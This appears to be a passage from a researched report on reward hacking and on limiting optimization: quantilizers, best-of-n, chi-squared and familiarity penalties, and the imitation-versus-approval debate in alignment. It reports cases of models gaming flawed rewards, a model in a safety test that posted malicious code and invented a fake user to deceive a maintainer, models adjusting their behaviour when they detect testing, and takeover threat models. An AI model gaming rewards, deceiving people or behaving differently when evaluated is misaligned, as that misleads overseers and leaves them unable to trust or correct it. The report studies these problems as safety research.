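Sriraman and Block proposed returning a random answer from the top 1/M by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The table applies quantilizers to the running example, with a true value of 0.8 for sound answers and 0.2 for wrong ones.

| q | Error rate | Average score from the rater | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.802 | 0.793 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.804 | 0.788 |
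| 0.1 | 10% | 0.820 | 0.740 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.200 |

Lowering q below 0.9 makes the results worse here, because at 0.9 the quantilizer has already removed every recognized error, and a smaller q only concentrates the overrated answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this pattern, in which lowering q seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly.

To choose q well, a developer needs to know how much the rater overrates answers on average, but not which answers. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true value into the score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k over the demonstrations, the quantilizer's true value is at least

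average score − k/q.

In the example, the rater overrates 1% of answers by 0.8, so k is 0.008. At q = 0.5 the bound is 0.804 − 0.016 = 0.788, which equals the true value in the table. A developer who knew k could compute the bound for each q and would choose q = 0.9.

The guarantee weakens if the rater also underrates good answers. Severe overrating and severe underrating can cancel out in the average, and a quantilizer may keep the overrated answers while discarding the underrated ones. Carey proves that if overrating is limited but underrating is not, either pure imitation or pure optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither is limited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

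Estimating k is also hard when a single action could be extremely costly, because a sample of demonstrations may not include that action. A commenter on the blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the safety guarantee needs a limit on each action's hidden cost, and the post's author doubts that useful limits exist.

The bound doesn't help if ε/q is higher than developers can tolerate. Suppose they can accept a particular disaster once in a million answers, but the reference policy already causes it once in 100,000. If the rater overrates the disastrous answer, no choice of q makes it rarer. The bound also weakens when an agent makes repeated choices. An agent that quantilizes five successive actions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of five up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the agent quantilizes over whole plans instead, the factor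 is at most ten.

Carey tested quantilizers by training agents to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one task, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

The quantilizers achieved higher true performance than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. On the robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

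The cap also limits how often a quantilizer gives rare, excellent answers. With q = 0.1, an excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times can appear at most once in 1,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any gain in power brings a matching loss of safety and the method takes a lot of computation. At q = 0.01, a developer discards about 99 answers for each one kept. One commenter on the post considers this trade-off less important than whether the training distribution is safe to begin with.

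### A smaller n or an earlier stop

The simplest way to limit optimization in best-of-n is to use a smaller n. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so a mistake with reference probability ε has probability at most nε. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose n. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of answers with both the reward model's scores and true scores, which might come from a stronger but more expensive judge. It estimates how average true quality changes with n and finds the value of n where the change is zero.

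They state that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the search easy. This holds if quality rises and then falls across the score range, as in the running example, but not in general. If the top-scoring one in 100,000 answers were sound again, for example, best-of-n would give a sound answer 97% of the time at n = 2, about 1% at n = 500 and almost always at n = 1,000,000.

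The calibration sample must also be large enough to contain the rare mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is overrated, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no overrated answers. The algorithm would then favor the largest available n, even though best-of-1,000 would return an overrated answer 9.5% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. As n grows, this approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so further draws stop increasing the strength of optimization. In a simulation where the reward model's scores were wrong only for the 5% of answers it rated highest, a well-chosen setting raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When the scores always conflicted with true quality, the best setting left the reference policy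 unchanged.

Stopping training early is reinforcement learning's equivalent of using a smaller n in best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect on true quality as a KL penalty. Early stopping sets no fixed limit on how common a rare mistake can become, because how far the mistake has spread by a given step depends on the run.

Developers who stop training early need a measure of quality that doesn't share the rater's mistakes. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that monitors separate evaluation scores and ends runs in which the reward has diverged from them. In simulations that mixed healthy and failing runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were failing, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point, or when the training loss leveled off, either ended far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many failing ones.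 The system has not yet been tested on real training records. It would also have been little help with OpenAI's April 2025 update if it had relied on the same kind of user ratings as the reward.

Stopping optimization too early gives up improvements that the ratings could have produced. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that optimizing an imperfect reward can beat having no information if the optimization is weak enough. This is a reason to look for an intermediate amount of optimization, but the result doesn't show what that amount is.

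### A penalty that grows with rarity

Huang and colleagues, who proved the earlier bounds on best-of-n, designed an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)².

The idea came from research on training models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* added such a penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

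The χ² divergence heavily penalizes answers that are rare under the reference policy because it squares the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If a policy always makes a mistake that has probability ε under the reference policy, its χ² divergence is (1/ε − 1)/2. This is 49.5 for a mistake that the reference policy makes once in a hundred answers and about 500,000 for one it makes once in a million. The KL divergence only triples between these two cases.

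The χ² divergence also limits the effect of scoring errors. If e² is the reward model's average squared error over the reference policy's answers, the average size of its error over a new policy's answers is at most

√((1 + 2χ²) · e²).

In the running example, e² is 0.0064. A policy that always gives the overrated answer has 1 + 2χ² = 100, so the bound is 0.8, exactly the amount by which the rater overrates that answer.

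With weight γ on the penalty (the paper calls it β), the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/γ),

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight grows in a straight line with its score, where the KL formula makes it grow exponentially. If scores run from 0 to R, no answer becomes more than 1 + R/γ times as likely.

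The algorithm samples from this policy without training a model:

1. It draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them and finds the λ for which their average weight is 1.
2. It goes through a set of N answers in order and accepts each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the weight of the highest possible score.
3. It returns the first accepted answer. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

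With γ = 0.05 in the example, the cutoff is about 0.747, so the algorithm rejects every recognized error, accepts about 21% of the sound answers it examines, and accepts every overrated one. On average it examines about five answers before accepting one, and 5.1% of the accepted answers are overrated.

| Weight on the penalty | Overrated answers, χ² penalty | Overrated answers, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
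| 0.2 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 99.6% |

The same weight can produce different strengths of optimization under the two penalties, but the table shows that the χ² penalty fails much more gradually than the KL penalty. In the example, the lowest error rate achievable is 1.5% with the χ² penalty, at γ ≈ 0.54, and 3.4% with the KL penalty.

The difference is greater for rarer mistakes. The overrated answer makes up half of all answers at γ ≈ 0.004 if its reference probability is one in 100, and at about 0.00004 if it is one in 10,000. Under the KL penalty, the same change in rarity lowers the weight at which this happens only from 0.045 to 0.022.

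Huang and colleagues call their method *scaling-monotonic*, which means that for a fixed γ its guarantee holds at every sufficiently large N. Drawing more answers makes the algorithm more likely to accept one but doesn't change the proportions among accepted answers, so the example's error rate stays at 5.1%. Performance may still decline as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The guarantee also depends on γ, and at γ = 0.002 the example's policy always gives the overrated answer.

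With the best γ, the shortfall in true score is guaranteed to be at most proportional to e√C, where C is the coverage coefficient from the bound on best-of-n. That is the best rate any method can achieve. Choosing this γ requires knowing e and C, which developers usually have to estimate.

The team compared the method with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single random answer, for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

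| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Smallest | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K | Largest | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | Smallest | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MMLU | Largest | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH (advanced mathematics) | Smallest | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH | Largest | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The method prevented most of the losses from the weakest reward model. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The team also tuned γ but not n, which gave the new method an advantage in the comparison.

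### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

If two answers are equally rare and have the same score, a χ² penalty treats them alike, even if the reward model is reliable on only one of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative. Their method, *caution*, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model and lowers that answer's score accordingly.

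One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. This training requires prompts but no ratings. The network's predictions should be accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones. The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

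Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and the mostly non-mathematical BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
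| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Adding the penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked even better, which suggests that the model's scores did more harm than good. Choosing the most familiar answer resembles sampling at a low temperature, so it may also favor a mistake that many answers share.

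In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The predictor's penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the solution did not present its final answer in the required format. A short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. Larger predictor networks predicted the activations more accurately but led to slightly worse choices of answer, because they also predicted unfamiliar activations well.

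Caution works only if the overrated answers look unfamiliar. This is plausible for strange outputs that exploit a reward model, but less so for a common misconception or a confident claim with a convincing reference. In the running example, the overrated answer comes from the reference policy, so it would make up about one in a hundred of the predictor's training answers. Best-of-n would keep choosing it unless the penalty lowered its score by 0.2 more than a sound answer's. The method also loses good but unusual answers, such as a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar approach. Because it still picks one of n draws, a mistake's probability can rise from ε under the reference policy to at most nε, as in ordinary best-of-n, but a familiar-looking mistake may receive no extra penalty.

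### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

If developers know which kind of answer raters wrongly favor, they can lower the scores of only those answers. Shapira and colleagues derived a correction that does this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. It subtracts β ln(m₁/m₀) from the score r of every agreeing answer, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers and m₀ is the average over the rest. This multiplies m₁ by m₀/m₁, which makes the two averages equal, so optimization does not change the share of agreeing answers.

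In the running example, the behavior to control is the overrated answer. At β = 0.05, the required penalty is about 0.205, which lowers the answer's score from 1.0 to 0.795. The answer's share stays at 1% instead of rising to 38%, while optimization still removes the recognized errors. The total error rate is 1.0%, slightly lower than a quantilizer can achieve.

This method requires the most knowledge about the rater's mistakes. Developers must detect agreement with false beliefs and know how strongly the reward favors it. The right penalty differs from prompt to prompt, but estimating it for each one would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps such agreement from increasing on average. Agreement could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others.

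Developers could detect agreement by using a language model as a judge, training a classifier, or reading the model's internal activations. All three methods make mistakes, especially when an answer endorses a belief through selective framing without stating it. An answer that agrees without being detected keeps its full score, so optimization favors it.

Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the overrated answers in the example, or 0.1% of the reference policy's answers. At β = 0.05, the error rate is 6.6%, still far lower than without the correction. At β = 0.02, with the penalty recalculated for the stronger optimization, about 96% of the policy's answers are overrated ones that the detector misses. Testing the detector on a random sample of the reference policy's overrated answers would have shown that it catches 90% of them.

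If the detector works, the method gives up little, because the corrected policy stays as close as possible to the original optimum. But any sycophancy the model learned by imitation remains. If the detector also flags answers that politely correct the user, training will discourage those too.

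## The debate over imitation and approval in AI alignment

Alignment researchers were debating whether an AI system should copy people or seek their approval well before chatbots were trained to do either. In the mid-2010s Paul Christiano, who later helped invent RLHF, compared the two in a series of blog posts. An *approval-directed* agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly. A *copycat* takes the action it predicts the person it imitates would take. Christiano was considering systems that might become more capable than their overseers, so an overseer could overrate a harmful plan, not just an answer with a wrong date.

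### Copying moves together with reasons

In *Imitation and justification*, Christiano imagines training a program to play the board game Go by predicting human moves. The human players also explain each move, for example by pointing out which groups of stones are dead. The program learns to produce both a move and an explanation, but discards the explanation during play. Training on explanations should speed up learning, because they reveal structure that the moves alone may not show. It also makes some errors easier to correct, since if the program mistakes a living group for a dead one, the mistake may appear in its explanation.

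Christiano thought this approach had most of the advantages of approval-direction with very little risk of *perverse instantiation*, which here means winning approval in a way the overseer never intended. An imitator does not search for whatever the person would like best, so in the running example it gives the overrated answer 1% of the time, whereas a system that optimizes for approval gives it nearly always. Christiano also suspected that approval-directed systems would not have serious trouble with perverse instantiation in practice.

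His main doubt about imitation was that copying a person's behavior may be harder than solving the problem the person is working on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, later gave one reason. An imitator has to reproduce details that don't matter to the task, such as a person's characteristic errors, while a reinforcement learning system needs to model people only as closely as its task requires. Michael Cohen, a researcher who favors imitation, answered that an imitator only has to predict people in situations they will face, while a planning system must also predict how they would respond to actions it never takes. The mathematics of cloning supports Dai's narrower point about errors, because forward KL penalizes a model for making the demonstrator's mistakes too rarely.

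In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) wrote that his concern about scaling up imitation was that it may stop working, not that it will become dangerous. Developers would then replace it or add something else, so the safety of imitation is little comfort, because the risk depends on what they add. However, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano points out that demonstrators can use AI systems themselves, so a model that copies them could far exceed what a person can do alone. Imitators can also outperform their demonstrators by averaging out mistakes that the demonstrators don't share.

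### A robot that copies only the failures

Christiano's objection to imitation in *Against mimicry* concerns a learner too limited to copy a person exactly. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only by taking ten seconds, which the person never does. It can fail in almost exactly the way the person fails, so by many natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time.

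Minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(robot‖person), gives this result. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does. The robot therefore fails 100% of the time, even though no rater has overrated anything.

Other measures are less clear. Suppose a judge sees one attempt and must guess whether the person or the robot made it. The best possible judge is right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly in 95% of attempts and fails in the rest. Behavior cloning minimizes forward KL, which is infinite whatever this robot does, because the robot can never match a three-second success. But if one slow attempt in a thousand finished in three seconds, forward KL would be lowest when the robot tried to stack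 the blocks 95% of the time. Language models give almost every answer some probability, so training one by behavior cloning resembles this case more than Christiano's original example.

The broader objection still applies. Christiano concludes that imitation does not guarantee that a system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want one, since the most useful thing the robot can do is something the person never does. He suggests falling back on maximization, for example by having the robot maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. That solves the robot's problem but brings back errors in the rater's scores.

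Cohen replied that a good predictor will learn as much of a person's behavior as it can, and that wishing it would solve the task in its own way is just wishing for safe AI. How much this helps depends on how closely imitators can match people. Christiano expected AI to become dangerous before it could imitate a person exactly, whether the obstacle was limited model size, too little data or training that gets stuck.

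He also proposed a compromise in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, both attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who made which attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still always completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly so that the robot could copy a successful attempt. Only Hugh is trying to achieve anything in the outside world, so Christiano considered a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

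The compromise limits what Arthur can learn to tasks that he and Hugh can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur never learns to move. Hugh also has to understand what Eva is reacting to. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which human players sometimes collect a star that the AI player cannot reach. Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human, and the AI player may then waste time chasing stars. Hugh can fix this by not collecting stars, but the clues Eva uses will usually be harder to spot.

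### Whether training will find the holes

By 2019 much of the discussion concerned *iterated amplification*, Christiano's plan for training systems beyond human level. A person answers hard questions by breaking them into parts and handing the parts to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model, either to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together or, using reinforcement learning, to give answers that the person and the copies would approve. They then repeat the process with the new model.

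Dai worried about optimizing for the overseer's approval. If the overseer's evaluation has a security hole, meaning some answer that gets a high rating without being good, then reinforcement learning with enough computation will sample that answer, reward it and make it more common. Dai thought removing every hole would be much harder than anything an overseer has to do for imitation. Experiments up to then had often avoided this kind of gaming, but he thought this was probably because they used too little computation to find the holes.

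This argument is about scoring errors. The amount of computation needed to find the exploit depends on how rare it is and on whether answers close to it also score well. If they do, reinforcement learning can reach the exploit in steps.

Dai's forecast has held up. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite developers' own documentation as evidence that recent frontier models exploit flaws in their rewards, and add that the exploits have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Penalizing the exploits that a monitor detects can teach a model to use ones the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected exploits to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent exploits that the monitors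 had missed.

Christiano suggested to Dai that they keep the trained policy close to an attempted imitation, with a KL penalty or something like a quantilizer. He also suggested "meeting halfway". He called these ideas tricky but possibly helpful.

Cohen and colleagues, who tested a capped KL divergence on a simulated teacher, also give a theoretical reason to doubt the first suggestion. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, giving more to those with short programs. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Demonstrations from before the event provide no evidence against it. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to specify, this hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the hypothesis that the person always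 behaves normally. A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ ln 2 nats.

For a clause of 20 bits, that is 13.9 nats, about the same as for always making a one-in-a-million mistake. A realistic clause would be longer, but the total covers everything the policy does after the event, however long it runs. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Nobody can build an imitator like this one, so the theorem applies to language models only by analogy. The team proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory but is also impractical to compute exactly.

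Christiano's broader reply to Dai was that developers have to fix the holes anyway. Searching many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good way to solve problems, and a system that never did so would lose out to systems that did. Iterated amplification also optimizes, because the people in it are trying to find good answers.

Dai answered that it matters who does the searching. An overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to look at and which kinds to avoid because they might trigger a flaw in the evaluation. Reinforcement learning searches blindly, under restrictions that developers set in advance for every situation. Christiano said he mostly hoped to remove the overseer's weaknesses by *security amplification*, in which many copies working together would be harder to fool than one. He had already acknowledged that this would not remove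 any weaknesses the learning process introduced.

Christiano's reply is about capability, since it would hold even if searching made a system less safe. Dai's is about errors, and it works only if overseers have some idea of where their own judgment fails. The rater in the running example has no such idea, so judging by their own scores, they would always want to look at more answers.

### Imitating a person who searches

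Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic, argued that imitation was a safer way to carry out iterated amplification than training for approval. He compared what each method would produce if training succeeded completely. Perfect imitation produces an enormous tree of people, each answering a question with help from the people below. The tree may have faults, but researchers can reason about how people would behave. Under the approval method, the tree also contains models trained to maximize the approval of whoever reads their answers. Hubinger thought it very likely that such models could game human approval. He also thought nobody knew what a perfect one would do.

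One possible fix is to have people write their own answer first and then rate how closely the model's answer matches it, which would turn approval into a form of imitation. Hubinger doubted this would work, because raters would still see the model's answer, which might change their minds about what a good match is.

William Saunders had already argued, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), that with unlimited computation reinforcement learning and imitation can both arrive at the answer the overseer would rate highest. Reinforcement learning gets there by trial and error. Under imitation, a person can ask the assistants to examine every possible answer and return the best one, and a model that imitates the result will give that answer too. Saunders agreed with Dai that gaps in the evaluation are a problem, but thought they affected both methods.

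Dai objected that if the person chose to search only a little, a faithful imitator would reproduce that restraint. Saunders replied that developers could instruct people to limit their searches, but that nobody had worked out what limit would be safe or whether it would leave the system useful. He gave a similar answer when Hubinger later argued for imitation, and added that developers could restrict the approval method too, for instance by having automatic checks or a skeptical judge reject anything unfamiliar. He agreed that imitation was probably safer for problems that people can solve without such a search.

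In the running example, suppose the person drafts two answers to each question and publishes the one they prefer. A perfect clone of what they publish is wrong 3% of the time. About 2% of its answers are overrated ones, and another 1% are recognized errors, which the person publishes only when both drafts contain one. If the person instead drafts 100 answers and publishes their favorite, a perfect clone is wrong 63% of the time, exactly as often as best-of-100, because the demonstrator has done the optimizing even though training has not. Saunders is therefore right that imitation alone offers no protection against a demonstrator who searches hard using flawed judgment, and Dai is right that a demonstrator who searches only a little passes on a low error rate.

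Choosing the amount of search raises the question of capability again. A commenter on Hubinger's argument pointed out that a tree of people is trivially safe if they agree to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim of safety means little without a stated level of performance. Hubinger accepted the point. He thought a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

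### Whether an imitator would learn to plan

The arguments so far assume that a successful imitator behaves like the person. David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* questions this. People's decisions come from planning, so a flexible model trained to predict those decisions will probably learn something like their planning process, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to pursue a goal without that limit. This could give the model reasons to acquire power or resist interference.

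Krueger was unsure how serious this was. He conceded that small mistakes in imitating people might be harmless, and that developers could choose models that were unlikely to plan.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the opposite view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let humanity die out if they had such control. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes the model toward good imitation. They reply to Krueger that a model smart enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. They add that a model that must fit all of its training data would need a strangely complicated rule to plan like a person in most situations but without limits in a few.

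In an earlier exchange with Cohen, Krueger called a version of this a very good argument but had not decided whether it settled the matter. He thought a neural network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn to plan as people do, with their shortcuts and limits, and that it could be dangerous in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about a well-trained imitator, so it does not cover a model that is still learning.

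Cohen and Hutter's main argument calls for caution on two points. First, a low loss does little to rule out very rare behavior. A model that imitates people perfectly except in one output per million has a forward KL of only about 0.000001 nats. Scattered slips of this kind would not produce a takeover, which would need a long series of coordinated actions, but a hidden tendency to plan might appear just as rarely. Second, the historical evidence is limited, because nobody in the record had the means to take control of humanity. The argument is therefore strongest for an imitator with roughly human abilities, whose safety comes partly from what it is unable to do. Cohen and Hutter themselves rely on this limit when they consider a model that writes a story about an AI conquering the world. The story would contain no plan that works in reality, because the human authors it imitates don't have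 one.

Later experience has mostly favored Cohen's side on pure imitation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) puts the chance that predictive training alone causes a catastrophic problem at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. He lowered his estimate because models trained only to predict have kept behaving as predictors even after being scaled up a great deal. These figures are personal judgments, but the drop is informative, since he had also warned that trained models might develop goals of their own.

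Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in 2025 he still considered it the most concerning threat. Such tasks directly reward acquiring resources and influence, so even a perfectly accurate measure of profit could select for a model that seeks power. This concern differs from that of the overrated answer because it doesn't depend on a rater making a mistake.

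### Christiano's warning in 2026

Developers combined the two approaches. They trained models by imitation and then optimized them, largely because optimization made the models more useful, as Christiano's argument about competition would predict. By November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano had become much more pessimistic about the result. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take control within three years. She explains that RLHF rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

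His example was an Anthropic model that, in a safety test, posted malicious code and invented a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. This is good evidence that a capable model will deceive a person who stands in its way, but weaker evidence about overrated answers in training, because the maintainer was an obstacle in the task and not a rater whose scores had shaped the model.

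Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The rater in the running example has a fixed blind spot that training finds by trial and error. A model that can work out what its evaluator wants could find a blind spot without so many samples, so the earlier estimates of how long a rare mistake stays hidden would no longer be reliable.

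Christiano still expects better graders and repairs to exploitable rewards to help for the next few generations of models, according to the interview summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. These fixes may stop working as models become more capable, because better grading requires someone who can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that both Hubinger and Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, say overseeing systems smarter than people remains untested.
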